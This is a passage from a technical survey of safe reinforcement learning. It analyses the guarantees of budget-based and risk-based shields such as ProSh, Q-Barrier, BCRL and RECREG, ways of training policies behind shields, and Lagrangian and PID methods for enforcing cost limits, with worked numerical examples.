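Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reply that Δ shrinks as the critic learns, and they list three settings in which earlier research supports this. One is Q-learning with a table that has a separate entry for every state and action. It converges to the right values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state, but a shield discourages this. Another is very large neural networks, if training drives their error to zero while their parameters stay near the initial values. ProSh's critic has two layers of 400 and 300 units, and they do not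 show that it behaves this way.

The last is fitting a critic to a batch of n recorded transitions, where the error falls in proportion to 1/√n. At that rate, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.0025 takes 40,000 times as much data. Results of this kind also usually bound the average error over the data, which can be small even when the largest error is not.

The proof also relies on two conditions that the implementation only approximates. The first is a fixed critic, but the training loop updates the critic after every step. If an update in the middle of an episode raises the lowest estimate V_C(s) above x, the robot has too little budget for even the lowest-cost continuation. The second is that the backup action exactly minimizes Q_C. ProSh has to use a trained backup actor, and where the actor misses the minimum, the next budget is too high and the leak grows.

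In the experiments, ProSh's average cost during training was mostly within the limit, and in the speed tasks this was true from the beginning. The theorem can explain this only if the critic was already accurate to within a few thousandths or hundredths of a contact. The evidence for safety in early training is experimental and covers six simulated tasks.

### Random exploration

To discover better actions, the robot must sometimes deviate from what the shield approved. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues model this as a policy that follows the shield with probability 1 − ξ at each step and does something arbitrary with probability ξ. If no step costs more than c_max, the deviations add at most

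ξ · c_max / ( (1 − γ_c) · (1 − (1 − ξ)γ_c) )

to the expected discounted cost. For 1 percent random actions, with γ_c = 0.995 and c_max = 1, this is about 134.

The figure is so high because the proof assumes the maximum cost at every step after the first random action. In reality, the shield resumes control at the next step and most random movements do little harm, but the bound does not account for this recovery. The paper suggests lowering the initial budget by the amount of the bound, which is impossible here because 134 is far more than the limits of 5 and 10. To keep the reduction below 1, only about one action in 40,000 could be random.

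ProSh's implementation explores differently, by adding Gaussian noise to every action, so most deviations are small and a few are larger. Under the theorem, every action is then a deviation, so ξ is 1 and the bound rises to the maximum of 200. A useful bound for small noise would have to include how quickly the cost-to-go changes as the action changes, because a slight change in steering between two hazards can cause a contact.

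The budget update offers some protection that the theorem doesn't cover. The pseudocode adds the noise before the update, so the shield deducts the critic's cost estimate for the noisy action. If the noise raised that estimate, the robot has less budget left for later actions.

### One step at a time

Q-Barrier has a guarantee of a different kind. Kwon and colleagues define an action's margin as the remaining budget minus the estimated cost-to-go, and a state's margin as the largest margin among the candidate actions there. Their budget rule subtracts the cost actually paid. The theorem then gives a lower limit for the next state's margin:

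next margin ≥ margin of the chosen action − Bellman residual − L · ε.

The residual counts only when it is positive, for example when the estimate was too low. The last term accounts for errors in the model that predicts the encoder's next description of the situation. Here ε is the largest distance between a predicted description and the actual one, and L is the maximum rate at which the cost estimate changes with the description.

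Suppose the budget is 2 and the chosen action's estimate is 1.4, so its margin is 0.6. The robot makes one contact, which leaves a budget of 1, and reaches a state where the lowest estimate is 0.7. The original estimate should have been at least 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the residual is 0.3. With a perfect prediction, the next margin must be at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which matches the actual margin of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

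As the example suggests, the theorem is close to bookkeeping. It applies to each step rather than to an average, so its error terms include bad luck as well as the critic's errors. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, landing in the bad state raises the lowest cost-to-go from 0.5 to 1, so the margin drops by 0.5 even though the critic made no mistake.

Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem "does not certify closed-loop safety." The soft shield can still choose an action with a negative margin, and the theorem does not rule out a series of such choices. Unlike the shield analyzed in the theorem, the deployed one uses the enlarged budget. With a budget of 2 and a factor of 1.5, an action with an estimate of 2.8 passes without penalty, although its margin in the theorem is −0.8. The critics also discount later costs by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a contact 500 steps ahead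 adds only about 0.61 to the estimate, whereas the budget counts every cost in full.

An appendix extends the result to whole episodes. An episode's total cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of all residuals, prediction terms and "selection gaps," minus the initial margin. A selection gap is the difference between the chosen action's estimate and the lowest estimate among the candidates. Unlike ProSh's bound, this one holds for each episode and not just on average.

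The initial margin is the budget minus the lowest initial estimate, so the budget cancels out of the inequality. The total cost is then at most the lowest initial estimate plus all the gaps and errors. This would hold even for a policy that chose actions without using the budget, because its selection gaps would be large. To get a safety guarantee from the inequality, one would have to show that the shield keeps the gaps small, and the soft shield only tends to do so.

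Kwon and colleagues also measured quantities related to the error terms. The table's middle column gives the average change in the lowest cost estimate due to the prediction error. Both this change and the residuals are in the critics' internal units, which may differ between tasks. The residuals also include discounting.

| Task | Prediction error | Effect on the cost estimate | Average residual |
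|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 67.2 |
| Point | 0.0077 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.0091 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0460 | 0.043 | 0.39 |
| Ant | 0.0048 | 0.051 | 0.72 |

Kwon and colleagues link the shield's caution in HalfCheetah to the large prediction error there. But the theorem includes the prediction error only through its effect on the cost estimate, and this effect was the smallest of the five. The prediction model also doesn't help choose actions once the shield is in use. The caution probably has another cause, such as the cost critics, unless the difference in units hides the true order.

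In SafeDarkRoom, by contrast, the predictions were almost perfect, but the critic's estimates changed so sharply between similar situations that even tiny prediction errors had a large effect.

### What the guarantee costs in reward

A shield that permanently stopped the robot would often meet any cost limit, so the reward a shielded policy can still earn also matters. For deterministic environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that some shielded policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy with an expected cost of at most d. The shielded policy's expected cost is at most d + 2E, where E = 2Δ/(1 − γ_c).

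The proof starts from the best policy and the budgets that an exact critic would assign to its actions. Some of these budgets may be too small to pass the test with an inaccurate critic, so the proof adds a reserve of E to the policy's budget. Because unused budget grows through discounting, the reserve grows by about (1 − γ_c)E at each step, which is just enough to cover an error of 2Δ without shrinking the reserve. The bound includes E twice, once for this reserve and once for the slack from the safety theorem.

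A designer with an imperfect critic therefore has to choose between the two guarantees. With d = 5, Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.995, E is 4. An initial budget of 1 guarantees that the expected cost stays within 5, but it may rule out the best policy. An initial budget of 9 guarantees that a policy at least as good as the best one is available, but the expected cost may be as high as 13. Both budgets approach 5 as Δ goes to zero.

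Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, an initial budget of d + 2Δ is enough to keep the best reward available if the shield updates the budget by subtracting the actual cost instead of using the critic. In the example, this lowers the initial budget from 9 to 5.02. They report using this version for deterministic environments because it performed slightly better.

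The same proof shows why ProSh's policy needs to output only two actions. For given budgets, the action probabilities must add up to 1, none can be negative, and the average budget can be at most x. These limits define a region with flat sides. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of this region. With only one budget limit, at most two actions have nonzero probability at a corner. A second kind of cost would add another limit, and the best mixture might then need three actions.

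These results establish that a good shielded policy exists, but they don't guarantee that the learning algorithm will find it. BCRL's corresponding result for deterministic environments is weaker in that it covers only deterministic policies.

When chance affects the next state, neither ProSh nor BCRL guarantees the best reward, and the loss can be large. Suppose the earlier coin toss is replaced by a random choice among ten equally likely places, with a limit of 0.1 on expected cost. Every place has an action that costs nothing and one that costs 1, and in one place the costly action also earns a reward of 1. The best policy always takes the costly action in that place and never elsewhere, so its expected cost and reward are both 0.1. ProSh's budget rule gives each place a budget of 0.1, so the shield permits the rewarded action only a tenth of the time, and the expected reward falls to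 0.01. With a hundred places and a limit of 0.01, the shielded policy would get one percent of the best reward, and BCRL would get no reward in either case.

The small loss in the grid-world test of *Beyond Hard Constraints* is encouraging, but random slips in the agent's movement are a mild form of randomness. The loss is greatest when an early chance event determines whether the agent will have anything worth using its budget on.

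### Limits on the probability of failure

The shield with safety levels, which Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall presented in 2025, has a similar proof. A failed state has a level of 1, no level is negative, and the average next level never exceeds the current one, so the average level at any later time is at most the initial level. Since every failed episode counts as 1 in that average, the probability of failure can't exceed the initial level.

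This guarantee contains no Δ because the shield computes the smallest achievable failure probabilities from known dynamics instead of learning them. The guarantee therefore holds from the first training episode, even if the policy that pursues the reward is a neural network with random parameters. The computed values can be slightly pessimistic as long as the value for each action is at least the average of the values for its possible next states, because then no residual is positive.

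RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method that gives each step a fixed share of the permitted risk, needs a different argument because it keeps no running budget. If a failure occurs after the shield has let through at least one action of the task policy, the backup policy was in control from the last such action until the failure. The shield had checked that the risk of failure from taking that action and then following the backup policy was within that step's share. The probability of a failure whose last such action came at step t is therefore at most the share of step t. Summed over all steps, these probabilities are at most the total permitted risk ε. The backup policy's own initial risk must be added to this bound to cover failures in which it was in control from the start.

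RECREG has exact, model-based and model-free modes. When the risks are estimated, errors accumulate much as they do in ProSh. If each estimate can be too low by up to e, the guarantee over T steps weakens from ε to ε + Te. In the earlier example, with 1,000 steps and a share of 0.0001 per step, errors of 0.0001 would double the bound from 0.1 to 0.2, and errors of 0.001 would raise it above 1.

Such precision is hard to reach from experience. A failure probability of 0.0001 is a tenth of the accident rate in the earlier example of rare costs, so estimating it equally well takes ten times as many tries, or about 250,000 in a single situation. A critic can also use data from similar situations, but its accuracy then depends on how well it generalizes to the rare cases that matter.

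A budget shield with a learned cost critic would have the same problem. With γ_c = 0.995, a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of only 0.0067, so a limit on discounted cost barely restricts late failures. Without discounting, each step can add as much as 2Δ to the bound on the failure probability. Over 1,000 steps, an error Δ of just 0.00005 can therefore add 0.1, which is the entire limit.

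## Training a policy behind a shield

The cost bounds for ProSh and BCRL hold for any policy that acts within the shield's rules, so they don't indicate how much reward the robot earns. The reward depends on what the policy learns, and overrides complicate the learning. For example, in front of the gap, the policy proposes driving through, but the shield executes the wide turn instead, which earns one point. The learning algorithm then has to credit this point to one of the two actions.

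### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four kinds of record. With a penalty of 2 for each override, the records for this step would be:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Gap | 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Gap | −1 |
| Executed action | Wide turn | 1 |
| Both | Gap, and separately wide turn | −1 and 1 |

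The next state is always the one the robot really reached, after the wide turn.

Storing the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment. In that environment, choosing the gap leads to a wide turn, so a standard algorithm can learn without modification. But every blocked action has the same value as the backup action. If the wide turn is the best permitted action, the policy can keep proposing the gap and still earn the highest possible reward. This does no harm while the shield stays in place, but the policy would be dangerous without it.

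Storing the executed action accurately records how the environment responded, so the data stay valid even if the shield changes later. But the data contain nothing about the gap, which the shield blocked, so its estimated reward stays at whatever the neural network outputs. If that estimate is high, the policy will propose the gap again. Storing executed actions also causes a problem for on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy. Suppose the policy proposes the wide turn one time in ten and the shield replaces the other nine proposals with it. The data then contain ten times as many wide turns as the policy's probabilities imply. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

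A penalty for each override gives the policy a higher return for proposing the wide turn itself than for having the shield impose it. But the designer has to guess the size of the penalty, and it can distort the task. Suppose a narrow passage earns 5 points and a detour earns 4, and exploration noise triggers an average of three harmless overrides in the passage. With a penalty of 0.5 per override, the passage is worth 3.5 points on average, so the policy learns to take the detour.

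Masking, the pre-shielding approach, avoids the problem because the policy can choose only permitted actions. The learning target must also take its maximum over only the permitted actions in the next state. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's output to fit a box of permitted actions, which must have the same center as the full range. Such a box can't represent the choices of a robot that faces an obstacle and can steer left or right but not straight ahead.

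### What the comparisons found

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with two kinds of post-shield, one that replaces a blocked action with a random permitted one and another that projects it onto the nearest permitted one. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In each setting, they ran five learning algorithms ten times each, counting two versions of the on-policy algorithm PPO separately.

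On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest overrides. Projection puts the action at the edge of the permitted set, and the next permitted set is often small as a result. After a few blocked proposals in a row, it can become very small.

The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both post-shields, and its reward even exceeded the average for the unshielded algorithms. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the stored action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The choice of algorithm made a large difference even with projection. On the pendulum task, with executed actions stored, the discrete version of PPO had an average reward of −0.52, where 0 is the maximum, and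 the shield still changed 28 percent of the policy's actions. With TD3, the average reward was −0.07 and the shield changed none.

Both tasks are small and use a model to verify each action, so the effects may differ in size with a learned cost shield. The advantage of off-policy learning should still carry over, since it follows from how the algorithms use their data.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not lower the highest reward a policy can eventually reach, if the safety limit allows no failures at all. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the robot out of the largest set of states where failure can still be avoided. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. Every policy that acts through the filter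 is safe, so none can earn more than the best safe one. The highest reward is therefore the same with the filter as under the safety limit, and an algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges behind the filter. The training records can contain the actions the policy proposed.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot behind two learned filters, with five runs per method. One filter simulated the backup policy forward to confirm that the robot could still stop, and it allowed no violations. The other used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the same algorithm without a filter. When the task was to circle quickly inside a walled square, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because it prevented many crashes from which the robot would have learned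 little about driving fast.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a cost shield. It requires a fixed filter, but a cost critic changes throughout training. Once the critic learns that the gap is within budget, every old record that pairs the gap with the result of a wide turn is wrong. When chance is involved, a limit on average cost may also have no perfect filter, as Heck and colleagues showed for failure probabilities with a coin-toss example. And unless the policy and the reward critic receive the remaining budget as an input, the shield will allow a proposal at one moment and block the same proposal at another, with nothing in their inputs to explain the difference.

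### Learning through the shield in ProSh

ProSh-TD3, the version of ProSh for continuous actions, stores the executed action and includes the override in the policy's training objective. One round of learning goes as follows:

1. **Propose.** The main actor receives the state s and the budget x. It outputs two actions, a₁ and a₂, their budgets y₁ and y₂, and the probability ρ of choosing a₁.
2. **Shield.** The shield raises any budget that is below the cost critic's estimate and calculates the weight λ of the backup action b. The three actions now have probabilities w₁ = (1 − λ)ρ, w₂ = (1 − λ)(1 − ρ) and w₃ = λ.
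3. **Act and store.** The robot draws one of the three and executes it. The algorithm stores the action with its budget, the reward, the cost, and the next state with its new budget.
4. **Update the reward critic.** This critic, Q_r, estimates the future reward of an action and its budget, given the state and x. It learns from the stored steps with TD3's standard loss.
5. **Update the actor.** The actor's parameters change so as to increase

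J = w₁ · Q_r(a₁, y₁) + w₂ · Q_r(a₂, y₂) + w₃ · Q_r(b, y_b),

where y_b is the backup action's budget.

J is the estimated reward of what the robot will do after the shield has intervened. If a proposed action exceeds the budget and the backup action earns less reward, J falls, so the actor learns to avoid overrides without needing a hand-tuned penalty.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built the shield as a differentiable layer of the network, so the update can calculate how a small change in any output of the actor would change J, accounting for its effect on λ. Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, who argued that policy-gradient methods need to include the action correction in the gradient to learn stably.

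An example shows how this teaches the actor to spend its budget. Suppose x = 2, the wide turn has an estimated cost of 0.8, and the actor proposes only the gap, with a budget of 3.1. The reward critic estimates 10 for the gap and 4 for the wide turn. The robot drives through the gap with probability 0.52, so J is about 7.1. Raising the gap's budget to 4.1 would leave more to spend afterwards but reduce the probability of driving through it to 0.36. J would rise to 7.6 if the extra unit raised the gap's estimated reward to 14, but fall to 6.5 if it raised the estimate only to 11.

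The break-even point is an increase of about 2.6, which equals (10 − 4)/(3.1 − 0.8). This is the reward that the gap adds over the wide turn, per unit of extra budget. More generally, for a single proposed action that exceeds the running budget, a small increase in y pays off only if

∂Q_r/∂y > ( Q_r(a, y) − Q_r(b, y_b) )/( y − V_C(s) ).

While the average proposed budget is below x, λ is zero and a small increase in any budget carries no penalty, so the actor learns to assign whatever budget will be useful later. Where the shield has raised a budget to the cost estimate, the gradient acts on the action. For example, it can make the robot approach the gap more slowly, because a lower estimated cost reduces λ. But the gradient also leads toward actions whose costs the critic underestimates, and does so more directly than trial and error.

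When the budget covers at most the lowest-cost continuation, any higher-cost proposal gives λ = 1. The proposed actions then have no weight in J, so the actor learns nothing from that state. It has to learn from earlier states, where the reward critic should give a low value to proposals that leave too little budget.

The stored data also go out of date, because the next budget in each record was computed with the cost critic at that time, and the current shield would update the budget differently. The main experiments compare ProSh as a whole with other algorithms, so they don't show how much the gradient through the shield contributes.

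### Rejected actions in RECREG

RECREG gives every action that the shield rejects a reward value of zero. Its rule for updating the task policy's values, the safety-aware Bellman operator, is

(B_safe Q)(s, a) = E( r + γ_r · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ) if action a passes the risk test, and 0 if it fails.

After an override, the table-based version moves the rejected action's value toward zero and the executed action's value toward what the robot experienced. This resembles storing both actions, except that it uses a fixed value of zero instead of a penalty.

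Goodall and Belardinelli chose this rule because a shield makes mistakes early in training. Suppose it let the robot through the gap several times, and the gap's value rose to 10. The slow lane is worth 5, and the wide turn, which is the backup action, is worth 4. The shield now rejects the gap. If each update moves a value a tenth of the way to its target, a target of zero brings the gap's value below the slow lane's after 7 rejections. Recovery RL treats the proposed action as if the robot had executed it, so the target would be the wide turn's value of 4, and the drop would take 18 rejections. Without the slow lane, the gap's value under Recovery RL would approach the wide turn's but never drop below it.

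Goodall and Belardinelli prove that each application of the operator shrinks the difference between any two sets of values to at most γ_r times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, the best values achievable with the permitted actions. The proof that this solution gives a good policy requires rewards that are never negative. If every step earns a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal, a permitted action might have a value of −20, which is lower than the value of zero given to a rejected action. The policy would then keep proposing rejected actions, and the backup policy would control the robot the whole way. The media streaming test task has average returns of about −21, so it does not meet this condition unless the implementation shifts the rewards.

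The convergence proof for the full method also relies on the backup policy, which learns at the same time, approaching the safest policy possible. As the backup policy improves, more actions pass the risk test, but the shield permits every action it should only once the backup policy gets there. To keep the robot safe, the backup policy only has to keep the risk from the starting states within the limit. If it stopped improving at that level, the robot would stay safe, but the task policy would have fewer actions to choose from and might earn less reward.

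This approach has two further limits. An action that the shield wrongly rejected early on has a value near zero, which can recover only if the policy tries the action again after the shield has improved. The solution is also best only for fixed shares of risk at each step, not for the total risk. If the shares shrink over time, the same action may pass at step 1 and fail at step 100, so the values would also have to depend on the step.

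### Adding budgets to recorded data

BCRL learns only from recorded data, so it cannot try a proposed action and see whether the shield rejects it. It first learns the cost critic, then uses it to add budgets to the data. For each recorded step, it draws a budget x at random between Q_C(s, a) and the largest possible total cost. It calculates the next budget x′ with its update rule and treats (s, x), a, r and (s′, x′) as one step of an ordinary problem without a cost limit. It draws new budgets throughout training, so each recorded step provides examples for many budgets.

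Suppose the shipping records contain a fast maneuver with a cost-to-go of 3 and a slow one with a cost-to-go of 1. The fast one appears only with budgets of 3 or more, so the policy trains on just the slow maneuver at a budget of 2 and on both at a budget of 5. Every record can be used, since even a reckless maneuver is a valid example for a large enough budget.

The last stage is ordinary offline learning. A reward critic and a value function learn from the enlarged data, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the action's estimated reward minus the value of its state and β is a setting. If the fast maneuver is worth 3 points more than the slow one and β = 1, it gets about 20 times the weight. Every training example already fits its budget, so this stage doesn't need to balance reward against cost.

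The wide range of budgets can make learning inefficient. With a maximum cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible discounted total cost is 100. Only about 7 percent of the budgets drawn for the fast maneuver would be below 10, although a designer may care mostly about limits in that range.

At run time, the robot updates its budget after every step and passes it to the policy, but the algorithm in *Beyond Hard Constraints* has no separate component that blocks an action. The filter works only to the extent that the policy imitates its training data, and the policy can fail to do so even if every example is safe. If half the recorded ships pass a buoy on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs one bell-shaped distribution may steer straight at the buoy. A network may also smooth out the sharp change at a budget of 3 and propose the fast maneuver when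 the budget is only 2.9.

Explicitly checking that Q_C(s, a) ≤ x before each action would catch some of these errors. But this would require a backup policy for when an action fails the check, and the cost critic would have to estimate the cost of actions that may not occur in the data, where its estimates are least reliable.

### Adding a shield after training

A designer can also train a policy without a shield, freeze it and add the shield only at deployment. This avoids retraining, works with policies whose training the designer does not control, and makes the limit easy to change. InferenceGuard takes this approach, keeping its language model frozen. If the policy trains in a simulator where accidents do no harm, it and the cost critic can also learn from hazards that a shield would have kept out of the data.

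But the policy never learns what happens after an override. If it still assigns the highest value to the gap, the shield turns the robot away, the policy steers it back, and this can repeat indefinitely. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of oscillation at the edge of the safe region and note that the robot may get stuck and never finish its task. A policy trained behind the shield gets no reward for heading for the gap, so it learns to take another route.

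A running budget causes a second loss, because the frozen policy does not receive the remaining budget as an input. For example, two shortcuts might each use two contacts, with the first saving 5 seconds and the second saving 30. With a budget of 2, the frozen policy takes the first shortcut it reaches, and the shield then blocks the second. A policy trained with the remaining budget as an input can learn to save the budget for the second shortcut.

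Jin and colleagues reduce the loss without retraining by letting the robot account for the shield when it plans. Their method is for small environments with a finite number of states and a model that predicts the result of each action. It checks whether the frozen policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the action values of all states within reach and simulates many steps from those states, with the shield replacing unsafe actions. The simulation updates the copied values to reflect these replacements, and the robot uses them to choose its next action. The original values stay unchanged, so errors in the model do no lasting damage. In grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route.

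In effect, the robot trains briefly behind the shield whenever it needs to. In an environment that doesn't change, the copied values approach the best ones for the shielded robot if the model is complete and N is large enough. With a smaller N, the robot may still head into a dead end beyond its horizon. A version for a cost shield would also have to simulate the budget, which would multiply the number of states to plan over.

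It is less clear how much reward a policy loses in practice when its shield is added only at deployment. Oh and colleagues compare their filtered policies with policies that never had a filter, and the unshielded policies of Krasowski and colleagues never had a shield either. Neither comparison tests a policy trained without a shield and then deployed with one.

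## How Lagrangian and penalty methods enforce the same limit

Without a shield, a robot can still learn to stay within a cost limit if its training objective penalizes cost heavily enough, but nothing checks its individual actions. The difficulty is setting the penalty so that the average cost ends up at the limit, not above it or far below it.

### A price that adjusts itself

A Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximize

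L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d ).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price in reward of one unit of expected cost. (It has nothing to do with the weight λ in ProSh's mixture.) While λ stays fixed and both discount factors are equal, the policy faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. After each round of training, the method measures the cost and changes the price:

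λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( J_C(π) − d ) ).

With a limit of 5 contacts, an average of 8 and a step size η of 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.01 × (8 − 5) = 0.03. It falls when the average is below 5.

ProSh's two-action problem shows what can go wrong. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and its expected cost are both p. The limit is 0.5, so

L = p − λ · (p − 0.5) = (1 − λ) · p + 0.5λ.

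When λ < 1, this is largest at p = 1, so the best response is to always take the risky action. When λ > 1, the best response is to always take the safe one. When λ = 1, every p gives the same value, so no value of λ makes the coin toss the only best choice.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.12 and the policy finds its best response in every round. It takes the risky action for 17 rounds, each of which raises λ by 0.06, up to 1.02. The policy then switches to the safe action, λ drops to 0.96, and it switches back. From then on it alternates between the risky action, which incurs twice the permitted cost, and the safe action, which incurs none.

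The average over all rounds is much better. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so after K rounds that started from λ = 0,

average of ( J_C − d ) ≤ λ_K/(ηK).

In the example, λ never exceeds 1.02, so after 1,000 rounds the average excess is at most 0.0085. A designer can use this bound by storing every policy and drawing one at random for each episode, which in the two-action problem amounts to the coin toss. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the limit badly. Most people deploy the last policy, and the averaging argument does not apply to it.

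λ starts at zero and rises only when the policy exceeds the cost limit. By the same sum, the violations total about λ*/η by the time λ reaches the right level, λ*. A smaller step size η makes the later swings of λ smaller but requires more total violation first.

### Why a right price exists

For any λ, the maximum of L over all policies is at least the best permitted reward, because the second term never lowers L for a policy within the limit. In the two-action problem, this maximum is 1 − 0.5λ up to λ = 1 and 0.5λ beyond. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the best permitted reward of 0.5. The difference between this lowest value and the best permitted reward is the duality gap. If the gap is not zero, no value of λ reproduces the constrained problem.

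*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. Reward and cost depend on a policy in complicated ways, but the proof uses the fact that they are linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are the average of theirs, so its reward and cost are the averages too. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the threshold d, and λ* is its slope. In the two-action problem, raising the threshold by 0.1 raises the best reward by 0.1, so λ* = 1.

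The theorem covers all possible policies. For a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), and this term equals 200ε when γ = 0.995. They point out that commonly used networks cannot imitate every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its spread. For example, a single bell-shaped distribution is a poor way to represent a coin toss between the gap and the wide turn, but ProSh's actor can represent it well.

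The gap can also appear when the limit must hold for a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears once the range shrinks to a single environment.

Even when the duality gap is zero, λ* may not determine the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability everywhere. But if one region has a higher weight, the robot can maximize its score by neglecting the other, and if all three places have the same weight, every policy scores the same.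 So no fixed weights ensure that the robot learns to satisfy both requirements.

To fix this, they keep updating the multipliers after training and give them to the policy as an input alongside the state, so the robot goes to whichever region it has visited too little. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. A multiplier used this way resembles a running budget because it records past violations and changes what the policy does next. The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it gives little protection in a single short episode.

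### Damping the swings

Neural network policies change gradually, which turns the abrupt alternation into slow waves. The price goes on rising for as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the limit. Cost then undershoots, the price falls, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as the behavior of an integral controller, one that reacts only to the sum of past errors. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which reacts to the present error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its rate of change. With Δ = J_C − d, the new rule is

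I ← max( 0, I + Δ )

λ = max( 0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · max( 0, J_C − previous J_C ) ).

Suppose the limit is 5, cost has just risen from 7 to 8, and the integral I was 2 before this round. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1, the three terms are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, so λ is 0.65. If cost then drops to 4, λ falls to 0.1. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 0.25 to 0.2, still a high penalty for a policy already within its limit. The derivative term acts only when cost is rising, so it can raise λ before cost reaches the limit.

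The two-action problem shows why this helps. Let the policy move gradually, with p changing at the rate α(1 − λ). Without the derivative term, and as long as λ stays positive, p then follows

p″ = −αK_P · p′ − αK_I · (p − 0.5).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with K_P as the friction. If K_P = 0, the oscillations never die down, but with any positive K_P, p settles at 0.5, so the final policy is the coin toss. The integral term is still needed because it alone keeps the Lagrange multiplier at 1 once the error is zero.

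Tuning remains difficult. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy is the same but λ* is ten times as high, and with unchanged settings λ takes far longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. A very large K_I also suppresses the oscillations, but it makes λ swing between extremes, and the policy earns less reward. Each change in λ also changes the combined reward r − λc that a critic has to predict, so Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost. Yu and colleagues cite the changing combined reward as their reason for not using a multiplier and instead adding the total violation to the state.

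*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same abruptness in the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian L is linear in λ, so the λ that minimizes it is zero while cost is below the limit and jumps to the highest permitted value once cost is above it. This happens even if the cost estimates are exact. A quadratic term smooths the jump, but λ still stays at zero until a violation has occurred, which is late if cost estimates are delayed. The paper's own rule also uses how cost varies between trajectories to set how sharply λ responds.

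### Making the last policy the good one

Damping works in practice, but proving that the last policy converges requires more. Lu and colleagues demonstrate their method on a problem similar to the two-action one. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other adds 1 to a second quantity that must average at least 0.7, so the best policy takes the first action 30 percent of the time. A standard Lagrangian method oscillated over 1,000 rounds, while theirs settled.

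Their method adds a small bonus for randomness, the entropy of the policy multiplied by a factor τ. In ProSh's two-action problem, the best response then becomes

p = 1/( 1 + exp( (λ − 1)/τ ) ),

which changes smoothly with the price. With τ = 0.1, the policy takes the risky action 73 percent of the time at λ = 0.9, half the time at λ = 1, and 27 percent at λ = 1.1. A price of 1 now singles out the coin toss. The method also shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update, at a rate set by a parameter μ. This stabilizes the updates but leaves a small violation of μλ where they come to rest, about 0.01 with the settings of the demonstration.

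The method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates to reduce the error to ε if it starts from a good initial policy, so halving the error can take about 11 times as many updates. If it solves the policy problem almost completely before each change in the Lagrange multiplier, the order is 1/ε², and halving the error can take four times as many. These upper bounds hold for small problems with a table of states and actions. For larger problems, Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that are log-linear in given features, but not for general neural networks.

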